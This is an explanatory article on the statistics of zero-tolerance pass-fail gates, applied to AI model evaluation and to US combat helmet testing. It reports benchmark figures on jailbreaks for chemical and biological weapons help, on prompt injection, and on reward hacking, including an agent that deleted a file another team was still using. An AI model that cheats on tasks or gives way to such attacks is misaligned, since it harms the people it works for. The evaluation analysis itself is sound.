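# Pass-fail gates on small test batteries: why the best system can fail them and how to set the tolerance

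## What a pass-fail gate decides and how it errs

A pass-fail gate is a rule that turns test results into a decision to promote or reject a system. Factories have long used gates to accept or refuse shipments of parts. AI developers use them to decide whether a new model may replace an old one. For example, *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a gate that accepts or rejects a change to a model before anyone uses it.

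With the simplest kind of gate, a developer might write twelve inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour, run the new model once on each, and promote it only if it fails none. A probe is one test input with a pass or fail verdict. These twelve are adversarial probes because the developer wrote them to provoke failures, and together they make up the battery. The new model is the candidate, and the developer judges it against a reference system, which is the system in use or the best one known.

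A system's failure rate is the share of probe runs it would fail over a very long test. This rate can't be observed directly, since a system with a failure rate of 10% will sometimes fail none of twelve probes and sometimes three. The tolerance is the number or share of observed failures the gate allows, here zero. The margin is the largest true loss of performance against the reference that the developer declares acceptable in advance. Tolerance and margin are easy to confuse because developers may state both in percentage points, but the tolerance applies to the observed result of one test, while the margin applies to the result expected over a very long one.

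A failure rate also means little until the tester defines how to count failures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter that treats an adversarial battery as a measuring instrument, defines the rate with respect to a population of prompts, a failure criterion and the attack conditions. Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of single attempts. If the tester samples 392 answers and records a failure when any of them is bad, the same model fails about 98% of the time. In what follows, a run is one answer to one probe.

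### False rejection and false acceptance

A gate makes a false rejection when it rejects a candidate that is as good as the reference, and a false acceptance when it promotes one that is worse than the reference by more than the margin. Suppose the reference fails 5% of runs and the developer has declared a margin of five percentage points. Rejecting a candidate that fails 5% of runs is then a false rejection, and promoting one that fails 15% is a false acceptance. A candidate that fails 8% is worse than the reference but within the margin, so neither verdict on it counts as an error.

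Pollanen (2026) points out in *The Price of Correlated Tests* that requiring a model to pass every test guards against clearing bad models but does not account for the good ones it rejects.

The rate of each error follows from one formula. If a candidate fails each run with probability p, and the runs are independent (the outcome of one does not change the odds of another), it passes all n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. A candidate with a 5% failure rate passes all twelve probes with probability 0.95^12, or 0.54, so the gate rejects a candidate exactly as good as the reference 46% of the time. The candidate with a 15% failure rate, three times as high, passes 14% of the time.

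Plotting the chance of passing against the true failure rate gives the gate's operating characteristic curve. Here are points on three such curves, all from the binomial distribution:

| True failure rate | 12 runs, no failure allowed | 12 runs, one failure allowed | 59 runs, no failure allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 99% | 55% |
| 2% | 78% | 98% | 30% |
| 5% | 54% | 88% | 5% |
| 10% | 28% | 66% | 0.2% |
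| 20% | 7% | 27% | under 0.01% |

Allowing one failure raises the whole curve, so good and bad candidates both pass more often. The candidate with a 5% failure rate now passes 88% of the time, and the one with a 20% failure rate passes 27% of the time. With twelve runs, no tolerance separates a 5% failure rate from a 10% failure rate well. Separating them requires a steeper curve, which takes more runs.

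*Acceptance Sampling*, a chapter of the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, traces most of this vocabulary to Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, where the curve was called a "probability of acceptance" curve. Colonel H. H. Zornig, director of the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories, gave it its present name just before the Second World War. Inspectors of goods call the chance of a false rejection the producer's risk and the chance of a false acceptance the consumer's risk. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* describes an industrial procedure in which the designer names an acceptable quality and a rejectable one, sets a risk for each, and then works out the sample size and the number of failures to allow. With the twelve-probe gate, someone picks twelve probes and zero allowed failures without first setting the risks.

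According to the textbook chapter, people who design sampling plans without statistics often choose zero tolerance "under the illusion" that a perfect sample means a perfect lot. If a plan checks 20 items and allows no defects, a very large lot with 5% defective items passes 36% of the time. In one of the chapter's examples, a factory whose output is 4% defective ships lots of 50, and an inspector checks five items from each and refuses the lot if any is bad. The inspector refuses 18.5% of the lots, yet the accepted ones are still 3.6% defective. All the lots came from the same process, so the plan sorted them mostly by luck. A pass-fail gate would sort a series of nearly equal models in much the same way.

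### What a clean run proves

Suppose the candidate has passed all twelve probes. How bad could it still be? Look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this exact upper limit for small medical trials in which no patient has the side effect being studied. For twelve runs without a failure, the limit is 22%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, twelve runs would all pass less than one time in twenty. The result is still compatible with rates below 22%, including some several times higher than a reference rate of 5%.

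The "95%" in this bound means that, over many tests, a ceiling calculated this way is at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this candidate has a 95% chance of having a true rate below 22%, because that chance also depends on how many bad candidates were in the pool to begin with.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for n above 30 to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. At twelve runs it gives 25%, so the exact form is better there. Drug-safety specialists apply the same rule when a given side effect does not occur in a trial. The bound is an upper limit and a poor estimate of the true rate, and *Exploring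 the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that applying the rule this way can assign an unseen side effect a higher frequency than it really has.

Carter and Woolson also use the formula to work out how many runs a test needs. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below some p₀, a developer needs at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p₀) runs, all without failures. The formula gives 59 runs for a rate below 5%, 299 for a rate below 1%, and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes gates that judge errors in critical fields, such as amounts and identifiers, by an upper bound of this kind. The bound stays above zero even after a test without errors. A small test without failures can still be enough to rule out a high failure rate. In Carter and Woolson's example, a chemotherapy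 drug damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients, and seven patients without hearing loss are enough to show with 90% confidence that the rate with an add-on treatment is below 31%.

If the battery is lengthened to 59 tests and the gate still allows no failures, a candidate with a failure rate of 2%, well within a 5% standard, would pass only 30% of the time (last column of the table). Pollanen proves a general version of this for a model in which each test sometimes errs. When candidates must pass every test, the share of good candidates that pass tends to zero as the suite grows.

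All of this assumes that probes err independently, which they often don't in real batteries. Twelve rewordings of one trick are closer to one probe than to twelve. Lonkar makes the same point about invoices from a single supplier. Pollanen works through a case with twelve benchmarks and 500 checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training), ten of which are good enough to release. Each benchmark wrongly fails a good checkpoint 5% of the time and misses a flawed one 30% of the time. If the benchmarks erred independently, a good checkpoint would pass all twelve 54% of the time, and practically no flawed one would. With an underlying correlation of 0.2 between the scores, a good checkpoint passes 62% of the time, and of the 490 flawed ones, an average of 0.4 get through. At a correlation of 0.4, the figures are 69% and 4.3, so only about 62% of the checkpoints that pass are good enough to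 release. Correlation increases a flawed checkpoint's chance of passing by a much larger factor than a good one's. These figures are calculated from a model rather than measured in a working pipeline, but they are a reason not to count twelve similar probes as twelve pieces of evidence.

The bound also covers only the kind of input that the battery samples. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested a set of automatic checks on AI agents' work by feeding them 209 deliberately broken pieces of work. The checks accepted none, which put the false acceptance rate below 1.8%. The same checks then wrongly accepted 23.3% of work broken in new ways. The 1.8% bound was correct for the old kinds of damage, which earlier repairs to the checks had already dealt with. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) treats this as normal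 in AI testing: even an arbitrarily long period of observation may miss some kinds of failure, so a developer can at best bound the chance that the next output contains a new one.

### Fixed standards and comparisons

The twelve-probe gate is an absolute gate, which holds every candidate to a fixed standard regardless of how the reference would have done. A relative gate passes a candidate unless it is worse than the reference by more than a set margin. Either gate can pass a candidate that the other rejects. An absolute gate can reject the best existing system because no system meets the standard yet, and a relative gate can promote a dangerous system because its predecessor was just as dangerous.

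Developers do stop releases on such grounds. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before its planned release, after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. The grounds were both relative and absolute. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed against its predecessor in two areas and also missed the company's bar, in an interview carried by Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

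*OmniPilot* (2026), a tool that predicts how fast language models will run on different computing clusters, uses a small relative gate. It replaces its prediction model only if the new one's error is at most 0.5 percentage points worse than the old one's and the new one has trained on at least as much data. In the one update cycle on record, the average error rose from 5.89% to 6.19%, which was within the tolerance, so the new version was adopted. But if each new version becomes the next reference, the rule allows ten such increases in a row. A developer who cares about the total increase also needs an absolute limit on error.

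The OmniPilot rule applies its 0.5-point margin to measured error, so the margin acts as a tolerance. Using a margin this way ignores chance. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated a gate that promotes whenever the candidate's observed pass rate is no more than three points below the reference's. With 20 to 200 test items, it promoted between 29% and 42% of the candidates that were truly worse. A non-inferiority test is stricter, because it promotes only when the data rule out a loss larger than the margin. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) bases its procedure on such a test. The procedure runs both systems on the same examples, releases the candidate if the test succeeds, and otherwise keeps the old system. With little data, it will usually keep the old system even when the new one is just as good.

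### Two meanings of "cannot pass"

People say that a system cannot pass a gate when they mean either of two things, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes a model is unlikely to pass but can still do so by chance. A model that fails half of all runs has one chance in 4,096 of passing all twelve probes. A model that fails 20% of runs passes about 7% of the time on one attempt, and about 51% of the time if its developer may try ten times with fresh runs. For this reason, *Certifying Model Upgrades* counts a repaired candidate as a new statistical attempt, which needs new data or a plan fixed in advance. A good system can also fail by chance. In equivalence tests for generic drugs, even a reference product can fail a comparison with itself. More runs or a better tolerance will help when chance is the problem.

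In other cases the design makes passing impossible. Suppose twelve runs must show, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 5%. A flawless system would have 0 failures in 12 runs, but the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 22%, so it would always fail the gate. A single bad probe can also make passing impossible. If a model always fails one of twelve probes and never fails the others, its average failure rate is 8.3%, and (1 − p)^n would give it a 35% chance of passing. Its actual chance is zero, however many times it retries. The formula assumes the same failure rate on every run, as if the developer drew each probe afresh from a large pool. On a fixed battery, the chance of a clean run is the product of the chances of passing each probe, and here one of those chances is zero.

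Running the reference through the gate several times, as if it were the candidate, helps to distinguish chance failures from real faults. If different probes fail each time, chance is the likelier explanation. If the same probe fails every time, the developer should read that probe and its verdicts before deciding anything about the candidate, because the fault may be in the system or in the test.

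## Twelve adversarial probes with no failure allowed

Published test results can be used to estimate how current models would do at the twelve-probe gate. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, launched a public record of its results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, at the start of December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and 78 models. The company writes the benchmarks and keeps the items private to keep them out of training data. It also pays for these public evaluations, though it sells private ones to AI developers, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

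### Current models at the gate

Two of the benchmarks measure how well a model's safeguards hold when someone tries to get help with chemical or biological weapons. The failure rate is the chance that the safeguards break within one attempt. A third benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was still using. This test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. For each scenario, Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated, then publishes the average across scenarios.

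Here are the rates for three models from November 2026. The figure in brackets is the chance of passing all twelve probes, if the probes come from the same pool as the benchmark and fail independently.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% (84%) | 2.9% (70%) | 0.8% (91%) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% (76%) | 3.3% (67%) | 1.1% (88%) |
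| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% (49%) | 6.2% (46%) | 8.0% (37%) |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest reward-hacking rate of the 20 models Gray Swan tested on that benchmark, but it would still fail the gate about one time in eleven. If a developer ran twelve probes in each of the three areas and allowed no failures among the 36, Astra would pass 54% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon 8% of the time.

The gate does favour the better model. Suppose both models take the chemical-misuse version once. Astra alone passes 43% of the time, and Neon alone passes 8%. In about half of cases they get the same verdict, usually a pass, so the developer learns nothing about which is better.

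No single model leads on everything. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers got through within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Argon and 94.3% of the time against the weakest model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures almost directly measure how often each model would fail a 15-probe gate with no failures allowed, without assuming that the probes are independent. Argon would pass about 98% of the time and Nemotron about 6%. A short gate like this sorts systems well when they differ this much, but poorly when their rates are a few points apart, as they usually are when a developer replaces one good model with another.

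The published rates are uncertain. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both from Anthropic, each cheated in 4.1% of runs, which would give each a 61% chance of passing. But Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. At the lower end it would pass 87% of the time, and at the upper end 38%. So even with results from a benchmark much larger than twelve probes, we can't tell whether Opus 5.5 would usually pass this gate or usually fail it.

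To pass 95% of the time, a model must have a failure rate below 0.43%, since 0.9957^12 is about 0.95. None of the nine rates in the table is that low. The lowest rate in Gray Swan's November red-teaming competition, where members of the public try to break anonymous models, was 0.3% per attempt, for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that Gray Swan wants reward hacking to come very close to zero. That is a reasonable goal for the true rate, but requiring no failures in twelve runs is a poor way to check progress towards it. The rule rejects a model with a 0.8% failure rate one time in eleven and passes a model with an 8% failure rate more than one time in three.

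### Easy questions

Good models can also fail probes that aren't attacks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

On a single try, the five best models answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. At those rates, a model would get all twelve of a random set of questions right between 61% and 78% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also score consistency, giving a model credit for a family only if it is right across repeated runs and variants. This rule allows no failures within a family, and under it the same five models average 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Models that fail only 2% to 4% of single tries therefore lose credit for about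 one family in seven on average.

All five models score 100% if they get credit for a family whenever they succeed at least once in four tries. They can do the tasks but occasionally slip, so most of their failures are the chance kind described in the previous section. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two scores ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

### What an average rate can tell

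Most of the pass chances above take a single average rate per model and assume equal rates and independent runs. Without those assumptions, the average still sets limits:

| Average failure rate | Equal rates, independent runs | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 88% | 99% |
| 2% | 78% | 76% | 98% |
| 5% | 54% | 40% | 95% |
| 10% | 28% | 0% | 90% |
| 20% | 7% | 0% | 80% |

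The lowest values come from the fact that the chance of at least one probe failing is at most the sum of the twelve failure rates, 12p. The chance of passing the battery is therefore at least 1 − 12p, and it equals this minimum when no two probes ever fail in the same run. The highest values occur when the probes all fail together or not at all, because the chance of passing the battery is then the chance of passing any one probe, 1 − p.

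At an average failure rate of 1% or 2%, the formula gives a result close to the lowest possible pass chance, so it can't overstate the real chance by much. At 10%, the formula is nearly useless without further information, because the real chance could be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

Even when the formula holds, the gate does little to distinguish systems with similar failure rates. If half of all candidates fail 5% of runs, as the reference does, and the other half fail 10%, then the better half makes up 66% of the candidates that pass and 39% of those rejected, compared with 50% before the test.

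### Uneven failure rates

Probes in a real battery differ in difficulty. Here are four batteries with the same average failure rate of 5% and independent runs:

- twelve probes at 5% each: 54% chance of passing
- six at 10% and six at 0%: 53%
- two at 30% and ten at 0%: 49%
- one at 60% and eleven at 0%: 40%

Only strong unevenness matters much. In the extreme case, described in the previous section, the system always fails one probe and so can never pass the battery.

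The direction is always the same. With independent runs, uneven rates can only lower the chance of passing a fixed battery with a given average. To prove this, write q₁ to q₁₂ for the chances of passing each probe, and q for their average. The chance of a clean run is the product of the twelve. If they are not all equal, at least one of them, qᵢ, is below q, and at least one, qⱼ, is above it. Now change the first to q and the second to qᵢ + qⱼ − q. The average stays the same. The product of the two changes by

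q(qᵢ + qⱼ − q) − qᵢqⱼ = (q − qᵢ)(qⱼ − q),

which is positive because both brackets are. So the product of all twelve rises, or stays at zero if some other probe is certain to fail. Each step of this kind sets at least one more probe to the average. After at most eleven steps all twelve are equal and the product is q^12. Since it never fell along the way, the original product was at most q^12. Mathematicians know this result as the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means.

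How uneven are real batteries? *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) has unusually detailed data on this, from a small coding agent that attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. The agent solved 10 tasks every time and 83 tasks never. On only 35 did it sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Its average success rate of 19.5% describes few of the individual tasks. A gate made from the ten tasks it always solved would be one it nearly always passes, and adding any one of the 83 would make a pass unlikely. (Eight failures in a row don't prove that a task is impossible for the agent. By the bound from the previous section, they are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%.)

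Unevenness also makes the total score more repeatable. The variance of the number of failures in a fixed battery is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the probes, so a probe that always passes or always fails adds nothing to it. In the coding data, the variation within tasks gives the total score a standard deviation of 1.01 percentage points. The ordinary binomial formula, which assumes that all runs have the same chance of success, gives 1.75. A developer may therefore see a stable average from week to week and think the gate is reliable, when the average is stable because a few probes fail every time and block every candidate.

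Zero tolerance on a fixed battery is good at catching a consistent fault but poor at measuring occasional ones. A candidate that has begun to fail one probe every time is certain to fail the gate, even though its average failure rate has risen by only 8.3 percentage points. If the old rate was zero, the same rise spread evenly over the twelve probes would go unnoticed about 35% of the time. A developer who wants the gate to catch consistent faults needs to know that the reference passes each of the twelve probes practically every time.

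### Fresh probes

The proof applies to a fixed battery. If the developer instead draws twelve new probes at random from a large pool for every test, each probe has the pool's average chance of failing. The chance of a clean run is then (1 − p)^12 again, however much the probes in the pool differ in difficulty.

Both statements can be true at once. Suppose 90% of the probes in a pool are easy, with a failure rate of 1%, and 10% are hard, with a failure rate of 41%. The average failure rate is 5%. A developer who draws twelve probes once and keeps them gets no hard probes 28% of the time, and the system then passes 89% of the time. With one hard probe, which happens 38% of the time, it passes 53% of the time. With two or more, it passes at most 31% of the time. Averaged over all draws, the pass chance is 54%, exactly as the formula gives.

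Two developers could therefore test the same model with batteries from the same pool, and one would find that it nearly always passes while the other would find that it seldom does. Running the same battery more often wouldn't show either developer that the result depends on which probes were chosen, because repeated runs only improve the estimate of the failure rate on those twelve probes. A better estimate for the whole pool requires more probes.

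However, if the reference system was tested last month on different probes, a difference between its result and the candidate's may come from which probes were drawn. Running both systems on the same fresh set removes that source of error.

### Failures that cluster

Failures cluster when failing one probe makes failing another more likely in the same run of the battery. This happens when probes reword the same trick or when a wrong setting affects a whole test session. Clustering raises the chance of passing because the same number of failures falls into fewer runs.

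Suppose the twelve probes are three tricks, each in four wordings, and the four wordings always pass or fail together. A system with a 5% failure rate then passes with probability 0.95^3, or 86%, compared with 54% for twelve independent probes. This overlap reduces false rejections, but it also makes a bad system more likely to pass. At a failure rate of 20%, the chance of passing rises from 7% to 51%.

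Clustering and unevenness are easy to confuse because both make failures bunch together. Unevenness concentrates them on the same probes in every test, while clustering concentrates them in certain runs. Repeating the whole battery helps to tell the two apart. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, the agent ran the 128 tasks in two separate sessions of 512 runs. The number of successes on each task correlated at 0.92 between the sessions, so the hard tasks stayed hard. If a whole session could go badly, the two totals would tend to differ by more than the variation within tasks explains. The totals were 103 and 97 successes, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, so there was no sign of such an effect, but a single pair of sessions could easily miss a modest one.

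Both can occur in the same battery and shift the pass rate in opposite directions, so a pass rate that matches the formula doesn't show that the formula's assumptions hold.

### Probes chosen because they broke earlier systems

People who write adversarial probes try many and keep the ones that make systems fail. This makes a clean run less likely by design, and it makes the results a bad guide to how often a system fails in ordinary use.

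Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is an extreme case. Its makers tried every question on leading models and rejected it if a model answered correctly, as the University of Sydney (2026) explains. Of about 70,000 submitted questions, about 13,000 stumped the models, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. When the exam came out in early 2025, the best score was 8.3%, partly because the subjects were difficult and partly because the filter had removed questions that models could answer. By February 2026 the best score had risen to 48.4%. A model with that score would still get all twelve of a random draw of questions right only about once in 6,000 attempts.

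The filter for Humanity's First Exam was milder. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues ran each original question four times on each of five models, and kept it only if at least one of the twenty runs failed. A question that every model fails 1% of the time has an 18% chance of getting through this filter, and one that every model fails 20% of the time has a 99% chance. The filter shifts the exam towards questions that the five models fail often, but it also lets in many that one of them failed by bad luck. This helps explain why the best models score 96% to 98% on a single try, even though each question was built around some model's error.

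The size of the shift depends on how uneven the probes are. Take the pool from before, where the reference fails 90% of the probes 1% of the time and the other 10% of them 41% of the time. A developer runs the reference once on every probe in the pool and keeps those it fails. Hard probes make up a tenth of the pool but 82% of the kept ones. The reference has of course failed 100% of the kept probes so far. If it takes them again, it fails

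(0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41²) / 0.05 = 34%

of the time. The squares arise because a probe must fail once to get into the set and then again in the new test. So a system with an ordinary failure rate of 5% looks like one at 34%, and its chance of passing twelve such probes is 0.7%. If all probes in the pool had the same 5% rate, the second test would again show 5%, because the first failures would have been pure chance.

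An unchanged system can therefore appear to improve on a rerun, here from 100% failures to 34%. Developers who collect failures, adjust the model and retest it on the same probes should expect such a drop even if the adjustment did nothing.

Selection also distorts comparisons between systems. Suppose a candidate has the same 5% failure rate as the reference over the whole pool, but its hard probes are unrelated to the reference's. It then fails only 5% of the time on the kept probes and passes the gate 54% of the time, against 0.7% for the reference. The two systems are equally good, but the candidate looks far better because the developer gathered the probes from the reference's weak spots and never searched for the candidate's. Such a battery still shows whether old faults are gone. To find out whether the candidate is better overall, the developer must search equally hard for the faults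 of both systems, or choose probes without looking at which system fails them.

Selected probes also go out of date. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* mentions significant progress on the exam over six months and invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Adding those questions will keep the exam useful for telling models apart, but it will also lower the scores of unchanged models, so a fixed pass mark would become stricter with each update.

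Gray Swan's rates need the same caution, because the company gets attacks for its tests from public competitions. In its November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models, and 1,179 of those people broke a model at least once. On average, 2.8% of attempts succeeded. This rate describes determined attackers. The rate among ordinary users, who aren't trying to break anything, could be far lower, and a developer can't work it out from the attack data.

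## Combat helmets: 0 penetrations in 20 shots against 17 in 240

For years the US military approved combat helmets with a test that allowed no penetrations in 20 shots. In 2010 the Pentagon's testing office published a test that allowed 17 in 240. A member of Congress objected, and the office asked for an outside review. The National Research Council's *Review of Department of Defense Test Protocols for Combat Helmets* (2014) compares the two tests by their operating characteristic curves, which plot the chance of passing against the true failure rate.

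The helmet was the Advanced Combat Helmet, which the Army introduced in 2002. Testers put a helmet on a model head filled with clay and fire a 9-millimetre bullet at the helmet at a set speed. They record a penetration if the bullet makes a hole through the shell, or if any fragment of bullet or shell ends up in the clay.

### Where the 17 came from

A new helmet design has to pass a ballistic test before its maker may start production. In the Army's original version, testers kept one large helmet at room temperature, heated another, chilled a third and soaked a fourth in seawater, then shot each five times. A single penetration in the 20 shots failed the design. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Advanced Combat Helmet Technical Assessment* (2013), neither the number of shots nor the zero-penetration limit came from any known statistical model.

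The new test used 48 helmets, twelve in each of four sizes, divided equally among the same four conditions and shot five times each, for a total of 240 shots. The testing office then chose the tolerance using its 90/90 standard, under which a design with a penetration rate of 10% should have at most a 10% chance of passing. Such a design averages 24 penetrations in 240 shots. The chance of 17 or fewer is 7.6%, and the chance of 18 or fewer is about 12%, so 17 is the largest number that meets the standard. A test that allows no penetrations needs 22 shots to meet it, so the old test, with 20, came close.

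Here are the chances of passing each test, from the binomial distribution:

| True penetration rate | 0 allowed in 20 shots | 17 allowed in 240 shots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 36% | 94% |
| 8% | 19% | 35% |
| 10% | 12% | 8% |
| 15% | 4% | under 0.1% |

The curves cross just above 9%, so the new test is easier to pass than the old one below that rate and harder above it. These figures are based on every shot having the same chance of penetrating. The National Research Council committee found that the curves barely move if that chance varies modestly with helmet size, temperature and point of impact.

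### The case for the larger test

In June 2012 Representative Louise Slaughter wrote to the Secretary of Defense that a standard allowing up to 17 penetrations posed "an unacceptably high risk". Michael Gilmore, the director of the testing office, answered that both tests required the same level of protection and that the larger test was better at checking it. The National Research Council reprints both letters.

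Gilmore argued that four helmets can be unusually good by luck, so a small sample is more likely to pass a substandard design. It is also more likely to reject a design that meets the standard. Gilmore was concerned about such rejections because the services wanted lighter helmets for soldiers in Afghanistan, and one that met the standard might still fail a 20-shot test. A sample of 48 helmets is also large enough to compare sizes, conditions and makers. The old test used only large helmets, so it could not have found a fault in the small ones.

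If 10% is the right limit for the penetration rate, Gilmore was correct. A design with a 5% rate is then a good one, and the old test falsely rejects it 64% of the time, compared with 6% for the new test.

### What helmets in production could do

The National Research Council collected test data on helmets already in production and found 7 penetrations in 12,174 shots, or 0.06%. The maker with the highest rate had 2 in 1,285, with a 90% upper bound of 0.4%. To be cautious, the committee took 0.5% as the current penetration rate.

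A design with a 5% penetration rate is ten times worse than that, and about 87 times worse than the measured average, yet it passes the new test 94% of the time. Gilmore would count these approvals as good helmets saved from false rejection, but in the committee's view they are false acceptances. The extra shots made the curve much steeper, but the testing office put the steep part near a rate of 10%, and no maker's helmets were penetrated that often. A test of any size would have the same weakness if its designers based the tolerance on a fixed standard much looser than what existing products achieve.

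The larger test makes it less likely that a good design is rejected. A design with a 0.5% penetration rate fails the old 20-shot test about one time in ten and practically never fails the new 240-shot test. But at the measured rate of 0.06%, a design already passes the old test 99% of the time, so the new test could prevent few false rejections.

### What makers aim for

Makers aim for a failure rate low enough that they will probably pass. According to *A Review of Combat Helmet Acceptance Testing*, the slides for a talk on the committee's work, a maker needs a penetration rate of about 0.5% to have a 90% chance of passing the old test, but only about 5.5% for the new one. The old test, which allows no penetrations in 20 shots, therefore pushes makers to do far better than the 10% standard it roughly enforces. The committee mainly worried that the new test would remove this pressure and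 that helmets would slowly get worse.

The Army office in charge of the helmet had raised a similar concern about the first draft, warning that a test allowing any share of penetrations could have unintended consequences. The Inspector General found no evidence that the testing office ever discussed this objection with the Army office, though the Army office later accepted the 90/90 standard.

Nobody has shown that the old test made helmets good. Their low penetration rate fits that explanation, but makers had other reasons to keep quality high. They told the Inspector General that they were already working to a limit of 0.4% defective helmets, a tenth of the limit in the testing office's rules for finished batches.

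After a design passes, testers shoot a few helmets from each production lot and accept or refuse the whole lot on the result, a method called acceptance sampling. The old rules allowed no penetrations in five or ten shots per lot, so 23% to 40% of lots with a 5% penetration rate would have failed. The testing office raised this to between 25 and 65 shots with at most one penetration allowed, and 60% to 84% of such lots would fail under its rules. A maker that let quality slip to a 5% penetration rate would therefore probably get its design approved and then lose most of its production. This gives makers a stronger reason to keep quality up than the curve for the design test suggests.

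The National Research Council committee still thought this was backwards, since a design test should be harder to pass than a routine check on later lots. It also pointed out that the testing office had left out part of the industrial standard on which it based its lot sizes. Under that standard, a maker whose lots are refused faces stricter sampling, and after five more refusals in a row it must requalify its design. A maker with ten accepted lots in a row gets a lighter check. The standard is meant to press suppliers to keep their average quality up, and its text explicitly rules out using it to sort good lots from bad.

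### Choosing two points on the curve

The committee found no scientific basis for the 10% figure. The testing office had taken it from its body armour tests, and the old helmet test happened to come close to it. The office told the Inspector General that it used a common standard partly because people might ask why one piece of equipment had a lower standard than another.

Ideally, the military would set the limit from the relationship between penetrations and injuries. Since nobody had established that relationship, the National Research Council recommended a test to provide assurance that new helmets resist penetration at least as well as those in use. It allowed for exceptions, such as a lighter helmet that might be worth a higher penetration rate, but then the military should study directly how much protection to give up for the reduction in weight. If the military followed Gilmore's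 argument from lighter helmets, it would instead make that decision through a tolerance that applied to every helmet, including those that were no lighter.

To design a test around current performance, the committee fixed two points on the curve. In its example, a design with a 0.5% chance of penetration per shot should pass at least 90% of the time, and one with a 5% chance should pass at most 10% of the time. No test that allows zero penetrations can meet both conditions. The first limits the test to 21 shots, because 0.995^22 is already below 0.9, and the second requires at least 45, because 0.95^44 is still above 0.1. A 77-shot test that allows one penetration meets both. It uses about a third as many shots as the 240-shot test and separates the two designs far better.

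If the military still wants 240 shots to compare sizes and conditions, it can keep them and allow fewer penetrations. *Applying Risk Analysis to Acceptance Testing of Combat Helmets* (Hester and Freeman, 2014) gives an example that allows three in 240 shots. The table compares these two plans with two that the military adopted. One is a 96-shot version of the new test for the Enhanced Combat Helmet, a tougher model. The other is the Army's two-stage test, introduced in 2012, which allows no penetrations in the first 22 shots and at most 17 in all 240.

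| Plan | Passes at 0.5% | At 2% | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 allowed in 96 | over 99.9% | 99% | 65% | 7% |
| Army's two stages | 90% | 64% | 31% | 2% |
| 1 allowed in 77 | 94% | 54% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 3 allowed in 240 | 97% | 29% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

The 96-shot plan also follows the 90/90 standard and has the same weakness as the 240-shot one. The testing office introduced it by changing the criteria during the helmet's testing. In *Enhanced Combat Helmet Passes New Test Standards* (2013), lead engineer Kathy Halo called this change one of the biggest challenges.

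The result of the Army's two-stage test depends almost entirely on the first 22 shots. Of designs with a 5% penetration rate, 32% pass the first stage, and 97% of those pass the second. The other 218 shots mainly provide information about the helmet. The committee accepted this plan as a short-term solution because it restored the pressure on manufacturers, but it also restored the old test's false rejections.

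### Failures in one place

A total can hide a fault that affects only some helmets. The Inspector General described a design with 17 penetrations in the 60 shots at room temperature and none in the other 180. This design would pass, although more than a quarter of the room-temperature shots penetrated. If those were the true rates, the 240-shot test would pass the design a little more than half the time. The old test, with only five shots at room temperature, would pass it 19% of the time.

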